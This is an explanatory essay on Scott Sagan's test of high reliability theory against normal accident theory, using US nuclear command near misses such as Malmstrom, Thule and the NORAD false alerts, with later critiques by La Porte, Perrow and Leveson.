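# Scott Sagan's four factors of high reliability theory, from US nuclear command to AI labs

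## Two theories of accidents and the four factors Sagan drew from them (1984 to 1993)

High reliability theory is the view that good design and management can let organizations run hazardous technology with almost no serious accidents. Normal accident theory is the opposing view that serious accidents are inevitable in some kinds of system, however hard people work to prevent them. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) describe the two as the prominent sociological schools on the organizational side of safety. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, compared them in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He wanted to know whether an organization can run a dangerous technology for decades without a catastrophe. He studied US nuclear command, the military organizations that held nuclear weapons ready, watched for attack and passed on orders. He drew evidence from formerly classified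 archives, which his publisher, Princeton University Press, said held a "hidden history" of close calls.

To make high reliability theory testable, Sagan reduced it to four factors: leaders who put safety first, redundancy, decentralized authority backed by a strong culture and training, and learning from trial and error. He concluded that each fell short in nuclear command. The anaesthetist Fabian Purcell (1999), in a review of *The Limits of Safety*, found the parallels with hospitals obvious. The same questions now apply to AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models.

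A long record without accidents does not settle which theory is right. A system with a one percent chance of catastrophe each year has about a 60 percent chance of getting through fifty years without one, so even someone who believes accidents are inevitable should expect long periods without them. Sagan made a related point in his first chapter, as summarized in *Origens dos acidentes*, a set of lecture slides in Portuguese. Nuclear weapons had existed for only about fifty years, in the hands of a few countries, and things that have never happened before happen all the time in history. He therefore wanted to count near misses too, meaning events that could have become serious accidents but did not.

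### Normal accident theory

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), starting from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened and stuck open. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, because it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators concluded that the system held too much water when it was actually draining, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

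None of these faults was remarkable by itself. Perrow saw in them a property he called interactive complexity, meaning that the parts of a system affect each other in ways nobody planned or can readily see. His explanation also required tight coupling, a dependence between parts so close that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. In his half of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a later book-length debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, Sagan describes tightly coupled systems as having production steps that depend on timing and follow a fixed order, with little built-in slack. For example, a reactor core keeps producing heat even if the operators haven't worked out what is wrong.

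Perrow's prediction applies only to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He classed universities as complex but loosely coupled, because two departments may clash in ways nobody foresaw, but there is usually time to sort it out. He classed dams as tightly coupled but simple, because the ways they fail are fairly well understood. In a system with both properties, he predicted, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way no one has anticipated, and there will be no time to work out what is happening.

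This is also why Perrow refused to blame operator error for Three Mile Island. "The system caused the accident, not the operators," he wrote, a line that the essay *High reliability organizations* treats as typical of him. Operators do make mistakes, but those at Three Mile Island were acting sensibly on false information from the plant. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a US health agency's note on the book, says that complexity and tight coupling make a major accident more probable over time, regardless of the steps people take to increase safety. Perrow thought that some technologies should be radically redesigned or, failing that, abandoned.

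Sagan added politics to Perrow's theory. Perrow's argument, as he presents it, is mainly about the limits of knowledge, since an omniscient organization could foresee and prevent every failure. Sagan pointed out that people inside an organization also want different things: some leaders may care a great deal about safety, while others care about output, the size of their own unit or their next promotion. He thought these differences were needed to explain why anyone builds systems with such dangerous structures, and why organizations learn so little from their scares.

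### The Berkeley studies

High reliability theory began as an attempt to explain why some organizations that ought to have failed had not. In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study a few of these organizations, and the organizational theorist Karl Weick soon joined them. In an early paper on aircraft carriers, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) granted that the idea of "normal" accidents seemed well grounded in both experience and theory, then turned to a small group of organizations that appeared to succeed anyway.

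The group studied the US Navy's large aircraft carriers, the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system, and the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, names the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant as the third site, but La Porte and his colleague Paula Consolini also wrote about how the company ran its power grid. The work began with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier USS *Carl Vinson*, where managers from all three organizations decided that they faced much the same problems. After that, the researchers relied mostly on close observation. Roberts explains that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use because they require a researcher to already know roughly what is going on.

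This led to the term high reliability organization, which means an organization that could often have failed catastrophically but very rarely has. Rochlin later tightened the definition with a list of criteria, two of which are in tension. Such an organization must stay safe or lose its license to operate, but it must also perform at a high level, because the public will notice at once if it does not. For example, an aircraft carrier would be very safe if it never launched an aircraft, but it would be useless to the Navy.

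Roberts acknowledges limits in the three case studies. The researchers knew little about how their organizations had reached this level of performance, which took many years in every case. They studied units such as a carrier's flight operations and could not say what those units contributed to the safety of the larger organizations. Most research in the field also "selects on the dependent variable," meaning that researchers pick organizations that already look reliable and then describe what they do. An organization that did the same things and had a disaster anyway would never have entered the sample. Critics also objected that the Berkeley cases were simpler systems than the ones Perrow had in mind. The studies are good evidence that people can run these particular operations safely for long periods, but much weaker evidence about which habits made them safe.

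### The four factors and the rival predictions

As Sagan described them, high reliability theorists did not think people are perfectly rational, but assumed that organizations, if "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties." In their view, an organization has clear and consistent goals and works hard to shield itself from outside disturbance. Normal accident theorists see organizations as closer to what organization scholars call organized anarchy, in which goals conflict, members only partly understand their own technology, and the people who take part in a decision come and go. Most of the disagreement over the four factors follows from this difference. The table draws on the comparison in *Origens dos acidentes*.

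| Factor | How it should prevent accidents | What normal accident theory predicts instead |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership priority on safety | Leaders pay for safeguards, and everyone below them hears one consistent goal | Safety competes with other goals, and units and individuals go on pursuing their own |
| Redundancy | Backups catch what the first part or person misses | Backups add complexity, hide faults and can fail together |
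| Decentralized authority, culture and training | People nearest the trouble act at once, and shared habits keep their choices consistent | Tight coupling demands central control; military-style discipline clashes with democratic values; nobody can train for the unimagined |
| Trial-and-error learning | The organization corrects itself after each error and rehearses others in simulation | Causes stay unclear, people conceal incidents, and official histories flatter those in charge |

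**Leadership.** Backup equipment and constant training are expensive, so leaders' priorities matter partly because leaders control the budget. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whom Sagan grouped with the Berkeley researchers, summed this up as "richer is safer." Leaders also set the tone, and a subordinate who hears the same message every week has less reason to guess at what the boss wants. Sagan questioned how far down the ranks that message travels. A squadron commander whose promotion depends on readiness may take a shortcut that the general would never have approved. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Sagan omits leadership and lists only the other three safety strategies, treating conflict over goals as a reason to expect trouble with them.

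**Redundancy.** This means backup parts, people or channels that can do a task or catch an error if the first one fails. Roberts's carriers were full of it. They had twenty different communication devices, from radios to sound-powered telephones, and under a "buddy system" a second crew member watched what the first one did. The attraction is that reliable systems can come out of unreliable parts, and the arithmetic is striking. Take three safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

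1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000.

A fourth safeguard of the same poor quality brings it down to one in 10,000.

This calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If there is also a one percent chance of a single event, such as a fire or a bad software update, that disables every safeguard at once, the chance of losing all three rises to about 11 in 1,000, eleven times the figure from simple multiplication. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Adding a fourth safeguard only lowers the chance to about 10 in 1,000. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) opens with a British Airways Boeing 747 that flew into volcanic ash near Java at 37,000 feet on 24 June 1982 and lost all four engines. The crew restarted engines at a lower altitude and landed safely, but having four engines had not protected the plane against the ash. Downer argues that regulators rely on redundancy when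 judging nearly every complex technical system, and that ambiguities in the idea lead them to imperfect predictions.

Sagan went further, arguing that backups can themselves cause accidents because each one makes the system more complex and its workings harder to see. He also thought organizations add them for bad reasons. After an accident, leaders must appear to be doing something, and a new safeguard is visible. It may also bring some department more staff and money. On his account, an outsider can learn little about an organization's safety from the number of safeguards it has.

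**Decentralized authority, culture and training.** Sagan grouped these together because each depends on the others. The person closest to a problem can respond fastest, but leaders can hand over authority only if they trust that person to decide as they would. A shared culture and constant drill are meant to build that trust. Roberts reports that at the Berkeley sites, decisions followed the hierarchy during routine operations but moved to whoever had the expertise in emergencies, regardless of rank. During these emergencies, managers watched and stepped in only when they saw something about to go wrong.

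Perrow thought no organization could provide both the decentralized and the centralized authority that a complex, tightly coupled system needs at the same moment. Complexity requires operators to use their own discretion, since headquarters cannot foresee the odd combinations of faults they will meet. Tight coupling requires immediate, prescribed responses from the center, since the effects of a local improvisation may spread through the whole system before anyone can check them. The Berkeley observations partly answer this, because they describe organizations that switched between the two kinds of authority. But switching depends on people recognizing in time which situation they are in, which the operators at Three Mile Island could not do.

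Sagan objected to a strong culture because he feared that intense loyalty makes members worry about the organization's reputation, dismiss outsiders and dissenters, and in the worst case cover up problems. An inspector could easily mistake this unity for a safety culture.

In high reliability theory, **trial-and-error learning** means that small errors reveal weak procedures, the organization fixes those procedures, and the next error becomes less likely. Sagan counters that leaders would rather blame an operator than a system they designed, and that firing the operator is usually easier than changing the procedure. Operators know this, so they have good reason not to report incidents, and the organization loses the information it was supposed to learn from.

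The Berkeley researchers La Porte and Consolini argued in 1991 that a high reliability organization is reluctant to learn its central task by trial and error, for fear that the first error will be the last trial. Rochlin included this reluctance in his criteria. Wildavsky had more faith in trials, because without them there are no new errors, and without new errors there is less new learning. Sagan's factor covers both positions: an organization learns from the errors it can survive, and for the rest it relies on simulation and on imagining failures that have not happened yet. These methods are limited because people can only rehearse failures that somebody has thought of.

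### Weick and Sutcliffe's five principles

Many readers now learn about high reliability theory from a different list, the five principles in Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe's *Managing the Unexpected*, a book for managers first published in 2001. The principles are preoccupation with failure (treating small anomalies as warnings), reluctance to simplify, sensitivity to operations, commitment to resilience, and deference to expertise.

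The five principles overlap somewhat with Sagan's factors. Deference to expertise is close to his decentralized authority, and preoccupation with failure includes learning from near misses. But Weick and Sutcliffe wrote mainly about habits of attention, while Sagan's factors are mostly things an organization has or does, such as a budget priority, a set of backups or a chain of authority. The essay *High reliability organizations* notes that safety as a priority of top management, redundancy and well-designed safety training are not prominent in the five principles.

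An organization can therefore do well on one list and badly on the other. Before the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, senior NASA managers had evidence that foam had struck it during launch, but they dismissed the evidence because debris had struck earlier flights too. They clearly lacked a reluctance to simplify, and more backup hardware would not have fixed that. Weick himself complained in 2012, in a passage Roberts quotes, that the label had become a catchword that makes thinking seem unnecessary, as though an organization could earn it and then move on.

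## The test against US nuclear command: incidents from 1962 to 1980

Sagan chose nuclear command because high reliability theory should do well there. Its leaders already knew that an accident would be terrible. Money for backups and training was plentiful, and the crews lived under military discipline, largely cut off from civilian life. The United States had also gone decades without an accidental nuclear explosion. This "apparently excellent safety record," in the words of Princeton University Press, had led scholars and the public to regard the weapons as a secure deterrent. If the theory failed under these conditions, it would be hard to defend for a chemical plant with a tight budget.

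Nuclear command also had both properties that, according to Perrow, make serious accidents inevitable. In *More Will Be Worse*, his half of the debate with Waltz, Sagan wrote that a large arsenal is necessarily complex and is designed to be tightly coupled so that it can retaliate promptly under attack.

Since no accidental war had happened, Sagan looked at near misses and asked what had stopped each one. A near miss would support high reliability theory if safeguards had caught the faults they were meant to catch and the organization had then made repairs. It would support normal accident theory if the safeguards had created the danger, if luck had ended it, or if the same fault turned up again years later. Cases in which an officer's good sense prevented a disaster are hard to classify, because the organization may deserve credit for selecting and training that officer.

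### Leadership: Malmstrom and Vandenberg

Political leaders made two conflicting demands of nuclear command. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, even after a devastating Soviet attack, and they must never go off by accident or without authority. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, a phrase Sagan adopts in a passage that Milan reproduces in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. For example, an extra lock on a missile makes an unauthorized launch less likely, but it could also jam and prevent an authorized one.

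During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, US nuclear command repeatedly put readiness ahead of safety. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, was about to receive its first Minuteman missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. The Minuteman was designed to launch only on commands from two separate underground control centers, but only one was finished. According to *Building Malmstrom's Minuteman Missile Fields in Central Montana, 1960-1963* (Hallsell, 2021), General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, told the local commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, to find a way to launch the first ten missiles. Andrus's airmen wired the critical part of a second launch control unit into the finished center, so that a double crew could turn four keys there at once. The first missile went on alert at 3:07 p.m. on 27 October, and all ten were on alert five days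 later.

A launch still required several people to act together, but they were now all in the same room, and no crew at another site could withhold consent. The contractors also hadn't finished their tests. Hallsell adds in a shorter account, *Missile Crisis spurs untested ICBM usage* (2022), that nobody was entirely sure the missiles would work.

SAC did take precautions against an accidental launch. It ordered a check on the risk and had the silo lids disconnected and locked shut by hand, so that a missile that fired by mistake would explode in its silo. Before a deliberate launch, a maintenance crew would have to reconnect the charges that blew the lid open, then drive away as fast as they could. The 27 October entry in University of Arkansas Press' *Appendix 3.4 Wing I and 564 SMS Chronology* (2016) describes the missiles as closer to "emergency combat status than true alert."

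Sagan judged the episode more harshly, calling the rewiring a serious violation of the Minuteman safety rules because it gave officers the ability to launch on their own. He also found that someone altered the evidence before a later investigation to keep higher authorities from finding out. Connor's *Military 'bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis* reported these findings shortly before the book came out and presented them as a case of officers bypassing Washington. But according to Hallsell's history, the order to find a way came from the top of SAC. This is worse for high reliability theory than a rogue squadron would have been, because the theory relies on senior leaders to enforce safety. Andrus himself was uneasy, and later said that being 99 percent sure of avoiding an accidental launch was not good enough when the result could be a world war.

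SAC secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The tenth, an Atlas, was already scheduled for a test flight, and the base launched it over the Pacific at 4:00 a.m. on 26 October. Michael Krepon, who quotes Sagan's account in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), notes that leaders in Washington were closely watching the Soviet missiles in Cuba but did not know about the launch. Sagan worried that Soviet intelligence might learn of the warheads and mistake the test for the start of an attack. He found no sign that anyone responsible had thought this through. Krepon points out that Moscow had no early warning satellite in orbit in 1962, which was luck unrelated to SAC's precautions.

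Unlike the failure at Malmstrom, the one at Vandenberg happened because a routine continued when nobody canceled it. As far as the evidence shows, nobody there weighed safety against readiness and chose the latter. During the same days, a U-2 spy plane on a routine flight to collect traces of Soviet nuclear tests strayed over Siberia, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. President Kennedy was intensely concerned about accidental war, but his concern did not reach the people who scheduled the flights.

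### Culture and training: Duluth and Volk Field

Early in the crisis, the Air Force dispersed 161 interceptors across the northern United States. These fighters could carry nuclear air-to-air missiles meant to destroy whole formations of Soviet bombers. Each had a single pilot, so control of the weapons was extremely decentralized. Sagan explained in an interview for Racket's *The Duluth Bear That Could've Blown Up the World* (2021) that only the pilot's determination and training prevented the weapon's use.

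Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at the Duluth base in Minnesota mistook a black bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it, and the base raised a sabotage alarm that alerted other airfields. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, a klaxon that meant a Soviet attack had begun. The pilots started their engines. The commander telephoned Duluth, learned there was no attack, and sped onto the runway with his lights flashing to stop them. NTI's *When a Bear Almost Set off WWIII* gives the same ending.

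The pilots did what their training had taught them. Drills make people respond quickly and in the same way, so when the signal is wrong, everyone makes the same mistake. One of the pilots, Dan Barry, told a newspaper in 2009 that he had almost expected to see missiles coming in, and that the pilots had never before flown with a nuclear weapon on board.

The commander's phone call is better evidence for high reliability theory. He was close to the problem, doubted what he heard, and acted without waiting for headquarters, much as the Berkeley researchers would have hoped. But he had very little time, and a commander who trusted the klaxon would have let the planes take off.

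The immediate risk at Volk Field was that nuclear-armed planes would take off at night, flown by pilots who believed a war had begun. Sagan told Racket that "many steps" still lay between the incident and all-out nuclear war. People often exaggerate it. Purcell, for example, joked that the bear nearly caused an American nuclear strike on Cuba, which was not a mission for these aircraft.

### Redundancy: the bomber over Thule

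In the late 1950s the United States began building a chain of radars to detect Soviet missiles, including one at Thule in Greenland. SAC worried that if the radar's signal went dead, it would not know whether the cause was a broken cable or a Soviet bomb. The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command that watched for attack, installed sensors at Thule to report a nuclear explosion. SAC then added a B-52 bomber that circled overhead and could radio back what its crew saw. Sagan noted that SAC wanted its own source of warning as well as more certainty.

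On 24 November 1961, SAC lost contact with Thule, and when an officer tried to call NORAD, that line was dead too. A simultaneous failure seemed so unlikely that SAC ordered its entire alert force to prepare for takeoff. SAC called off the alert after the circling bomber made contact with the radar station. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, attributes both failures to one AT&T switch in Colorado, although AT&T had assured the government that it provided separate circuits. The telephone lines were therefore not redundant, but the bomber was a real backup because it did not depend on that switch.

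However, the bomber belonged to a force that stayed in the air ready to attack, so it carried four thermonuclear bombs. On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out on board. MiGFlug's *Thule 1968* (2026) traces it to foam cushions stowed on a heating vent. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the cabin filled with smoke, the power failed, and the pilot ordered the crew out. The plane crashed on the sea ice seven and a half miles from the base, and six of the seven crew members survived. The conventional explosives in all four bombs went off and scattered radioactive debris, but there was no nuclear explosion. The National Security Archive's *Greenland "Green Light"* confirms that the plane was secretly monitoring the radar station.

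Sagan asked what SAC would have concluded if one of the bombs had produced a nuclear explosion near the base. The radar could have gone silent, the sensors would have detected the explosion, and the bomber's crew would not have answered the radio. A single crash would have made all three sources of warning point to a Soviet attack. A backup meant to prevent a false alarm would have made this one more convincing. Sagan found that nobody at the Pentagon or SAC headquarters had imagined such an accident when they planned the flights.

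The chance of this depended on the bombs' safety features, which held in 1968. But when a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961, five of the six safety devices on one of its bombs failed, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. A plane crash strains all six at once, which makes a common-mode failure more likely.

The United States ended its airborne alert the day after the Thule accident, but Sagan found that SAC still planned to send nuclear-armed B-52s over Thule in future crises. Crews did not need bombs to check whether the base was still there, as a B-52 crew had done in 1961, so SAC could have kept that benefit without risking another nuclear accident like the one in 1968.

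### Learning: the false warnings of 1962, 1979 and 1980

Shortly before 9:00 a.m. on 28 October 1962, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a missile would strike near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. NORAD raised the alarm and learned that the warning was false when nothing exploded. The operators had been running a test tape that simulated a missile from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon and confused them. Overlapping radars that should have provided a check were not operating, and the facility that normally gave notice of satellites had taken on other work during the crisis.

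Sagan found that the military did not change the relevant procedures after this incident, or after those at Malmstrom and Vandenberg. In each case, higher authorities either did not hear of a serious safety problem or did not recognize one. As a result, he wrote, commanders repeated many of the same dangerous operations in October 1973, when the United States briefly put its nuclear forces on alert during the Arab-Israeli war.

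On 9 November 1979 simulated data again entered the live warning system. Screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews prepared to take off, and the president's emergency command plane left the ground without President Carter. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* recounts that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to telephone Carter when he learned that the alarm was false.

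Accounts differ on how quickly officers caught the error. The Union of Concerned Scientists says officials decided after six minutes that no immediate action was necessary, because satellites had not confirmed the attack. According to declassified records from the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway." If the records are right, the people in charge of warning believed the simulation for longer than the usual account suggests. A week later Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote in a top secret letter that such alerts were not rare and that he saw "a complacency about handling them that disturbs me."

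NORAD convened a review board to investigate and spent four months on analysis and testing, with a final test on 14 February 1980. NORAD (1980) compared the board to an aircraft accident investigation board. By June the warning system was reporting false attacks again, this time because of a faulty chip.

Hart and Goldwater reconstructed the failure for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). NORAD constantly sent a filler message to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began randomly replacing zeros with twos. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later showed more. SAC sent its crews to their planes to start the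 engines. The display cleared and then showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon received different numbers. NORAD's staff saw no attack on their own screens and had no display of what they were sending to everyone else.

Within minutes, officers at all the command posts concluded that the warning was false. The numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the satellites and radars, which fed some of their data directly to SAC and the Pentagon, showed no missiles. This is good evidence for redundancy. Satellites detect a missile's heat while radars track the object itself, so the two are unlikely to produce the same error, and neither depended on the faulty chip.

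On 6 June NORAD tried to find the fault by running its system in the same configuration as on 3 June, and it reproduced the error. False warnings reached SAC again, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. NORAD switched to its backup computer only afterward. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told Carter in a memo, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), that the same component had also produced a six-second false warning on 28 May. He added that engineers had changed the software after 3 June to recognize a repeat, but the change did not immediately identify the error on 6 June.

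Hart and Goldwater found that before June 1980 NORAD had kept no records of false information caused by equipment. Its spokesmen thought such errors happened two or three times a year. Without records, NORAD could hardly learn from them. It did count the conferences it held to judge ambiguous signals. Excluding routine ones, it held 78 in 1979 to assess possible threats to North America, and 69 in the first half of 1980.

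The senators nonetheless concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because "the human part correctly evaluated" what the electronics got wrong, and that the country had not come close to nuclear war. Brown privately told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious." Both judgments are reasonable. The officers caught the error, but they had to because of a badly designed message that nobody had questioned.

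NORAD then changed the filler message so that it no longer looked like an attack, added a display of outgoing warnings, and opened a separate site for testing software. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. Here the military accepted a small delay in exchange for safety, the opposite of what it had done at Malmstrom.

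NORAD could fix a particular fault after it had caused a scare, but it was much worse at dealing with the conditions that kept producing new faults. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programs for Congress, had already made recommendations about NORAD's computers. The Air Force did not act on them effectively, and in September 1979, two months before the first of these alerts, it accepted a deficient system. In 1981 GAO expected the new measures to prevent the same errors from recurring, but four years later it testified that the false reports had not stopped.

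### Why Sagan ended more pessimistic than Perrow

Sagan had not expected these results. According to *Limites da Segurança*, a set of lecture slides in Portuguese on the book, he first believed that a serious nuclear accident was a remote possibility, that redundancy was adequate protection, and that organizations learned by trial and error. He changed his mind on all three points after studying the records. He concluded that nuclear command had often avoided catastrophe through luck, and he gave four reasons for being more pessimistic than Perrow.

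Strict discipline is supposed to make people follow safety rules, but fear of punishment also gives them a reason to hide violations, as someone did at Malmstrom. Sagan thought commanders also underestimated how much extreme stress would affect people's behavior. Conflicts of interest were another problem, since middle managers with their own priorities make many of the decisions that affect safety.

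His third reason was that organizations have trouble learning even when their managers are interested and capable. There is an incentive to hide failures, and the flattering picture an organization presents to outsiders can also influence what its own members believe about it.

The last reason was that safety is hard to measure. Sagan questioned whether the aircraft carriers in the Berkeley studies were as reliable as they looked, since the Navy kept the accident records. He also doubted that good performance in peacetime exercises would carry over to a real crisis. His own evidence has the same measurement problem, because a list of near misses depends on what people chose to write down. A candid organization may therefore look more dangerous than a secretive one.

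Sagan blamed the incidents on the inherent limits of organizations, which better officers could not have removed. He did not think the people who ran nuclear command were incompetent. In the passage that Milan quotes, he wrote that political leaders had asked them to do the impossible, and that they had performed "with more success than we should have reasonably expected."

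## Objections to Sagan's verdict and later work on redundancy (1994 to 2011)

In 1994 the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* ran a symposium on *The Limits of Safety*, with papers by several of the people whose theories Sagan had compared. In "A Strawman Speaks Up," La Porte complained that Sagan had attacked a position nobody held. He also denied that the Berkeley research competed with Perrow's theory and described it as a follow-up to that theory, as Bourrier recounts in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (2011). Perrow praised Sagan's book as an enhancement of his theory but did not accept La Porte's attempt at reconciliation. He suspected that the Berkeley researchers had got too close to the people they studied to stay objective. Perrow and Sagan had the opposite problem because they worked mostly from documents, many of which existed only because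 something had gone wrong.

La Porte was partly right. His group picked organizations it already believed to be reliable, and it did not plan to test a general recipe. Rochlin disliked the label "high reliability" because it suggested a fixed standard, and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better. But Sagan did not invent the four factors, since La Porte himself wrote that these organizations stood out for "flexibility and redundancy in pursuit of safety and performance." The dispute is about whether another organization would become safe by copying them. La Porte and Rochlin did not promise that it would, although Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find something close to that promise in the work of Weick and Roberts. Managers have read the research as making it. Bourrier describes how "high reliability organization"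 became a label that companies want for themselves, and Sagan's findings count most heavily against this later use of the research.

Sagan replied that a theory of accidents has to include interests and politics, which he had added to Perrow's theory. Complexity alone doesn't explain, for instance, why SAC wanted its own source of warning at Thule. But Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that adding interest groups and power replaces Perrow's theory instead of expanding it. If he is right, some of Sagan's evidence weakens high reliability theory without supporting Perrow's. For example, General Power put readiness ahead of safety at Malmstrom, which a general could also do in a simple, loosely coupled organization.

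### What near misses can prove

No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, despite many close calls (Rowan, 2015, *A Perfect Record*). Leveson and colleagues point out that readers can take Sagan's near misses as proof of either luck or strong defenses. The incidents alone do not show which reading is right, but better records could.

Suppose an organization has three independent safeguards, each of which stops nine faults in ten. Out of every 1,000 faults, the first safeguard stops 900, the second 90 and the third 9, and the remaining fault becomes an accident. If investigators found thirty cases per 1,000 faults, rather than nine, in which only the last safeguard held, they would have reason to think that the earlier ones were weaker than claimed or had failed together.

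Those same cases also test the last safeguard. If it works nine times in ten, an organization has about a 59 percent chance of getting through five such cases without an accident, so a clean record over five is weak evidence that the safeguard is reliable. The chance of getting through thirty is only about 4 percent. A long list of narrow escapes with no accident is therefore evidence that the last safeguard is good, although it also suggests that the earlier safeguards are weak.

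Nobody can do this calculation properly for nuclear command. NORAD kept no records of false data from faulty equipment before June 1980, so the number of ordinary faults is unknown. The last safeguard also differed from case to case, so the record of one can't be used to estimate the reliability of another. At Volk Field it was a commander's phone call, and at Goldsboro it was the one safety device out of six that had not failed.

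Each incident has to be judged separately. The false alarms of June 1980 support high reliability theory on redundancy, while the outcome at Goldsboro looks much more like luck. False warnings recurred after the 1979 investigation, which supports Sagan on learning.

Another problem with near-miss reports is that their writers have to keep working with the people they write about. Mascini (1998), in *Risky Information*, analyzed 208 accident and near-accident reports from a large factory. Employees judged colleagues from other units more harshly than colleagues from their own, and were harsher when an event had left no damage. He took this as support for normal accident theory. His findings come from a single factory and do not show that the reports failed to prevent accidents, but they are a reason not to treat incident reports as a neutral sample of what went wrong.

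Normal accident theory and high reliability theory are both hard to refute in their general form. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* notes that no accident-free record rules out a future accident. High reliability theorists, for their part, can say after a disaster that the organization was never a high reliability organization. Roberts proposed that, to qualify, an organization must have had tens of thousands of chances to fail catastrophically without doing so. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) answer in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that almost any hazardous business still operating would pass this test, because one can imagine a failure in every second of its work.

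Perrow's chart of industries is easier to test, and it fits the accident record poorly. He classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet Leveson and colleagues observe that both have low accident rates. He placed manufacturing in the safest part of the chart, though many refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. In a footnote, Perrow conceded that he might have inferred how tightly coupled some systems were from how often they failed. A fair test would rate the complexity and coupling of particular designs before counting their accidents, and would compare only systems that can do similar kinds of harm.

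Sagan's narrower claims are also testable. An auditor can check whether two telephone lines run through the same switch without deciding whether accidents are inevitable.

### The engineers' critique

Leveson and her colleagues, who approach safety from engineering as well as social science, think both sides misunderstood the Berkeley cases. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled by dividing the sky into sectors, limiting the handoffs between them, and keeping enough distance between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. La Porte and Consolini had themselves written that people in these organizations worked with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations," and Perrow's theory is about systems in which nobody has such knowledge. Dulac and colleagues conclude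 that the Berkeley cases support Perrow if anything.

This weakens the case for copying the carriers but does not show that their practices would fail in a tightly coupled system. The engineers also rely on examples they chose, many from NASA, and argue for Leveson's own method.

They also separate reliability from safety. A reliable part does what its specification requires, while a safe system avoids unacceptable losses, and either is possible without the other. When the Mars Polar Lander extended its legs during descent, the movement produced a brief false signal. The software treated this signal as a landing, as specified, and shut off the engines. The lander crashed even though no part had failed. The pilots at Volk Field were reliable in the same sense, since they started their engines promptly on the signal for war.

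Backups do not help with this kind of accident, because a second copy of the lander's software would have done the same thing. The engineers accept Perrow's point that redundancy adds complexity, but fault him for treating redundancy as the only remedy. Designers can also remove a hazard, use a less dangerous material, simplify the system, loosen the links between its parts, or shape plugs so that nobody can connect the wrong ones. NORAD did something like this in 1980 when it stopped sending a filler message that looked like an attack.

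In the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson credits simple mechanical systems and three design principles for preventing accidental detonations of nuclear weapons. Isolation keeps stray electricity away from the detonators. Incompatibility means the arming signal has a pattern no accident is likely to produce. Inoperability means vital parts stop working in a fire before the isolation fails. These design features are a third possible explanation for the lack of accidental detonations, besides good organizations and luck. They cannot explain the early years, though, because the United States only began to build weapons around all three principles in the 1970s, after the accidents at Goldsboro and Thule.

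The engineers have an objection to each of the four factors:

- **Leadership.** Putting safety first is easy when safety is the job, as it is for air traffic controllers, and hard when the organization exists to do something else. Before the *Columbia* accident, NASA gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a space station deadline. Whatever managers said about safety, staff saw the deadline every day.
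- **Redundancy.** It protects against random failures in separate parts, and many accidents have other causes. An airliner flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the O-rings, small rubber seals, off the oil plugs of every one.
- **Decentralized authority.** The most junior sailor on a carrier can abort a landing, which works because aborting is almost always safe there. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandoned a landing came too close to a plane taking off from a crossing runway. The pilot could not see the whole system, and more training would not have changed that.
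- **Learning.** Experience is most useful when the technology stays the same and people understand it. NASA had known for two decades that foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank, and every attempt to fix it had failed.

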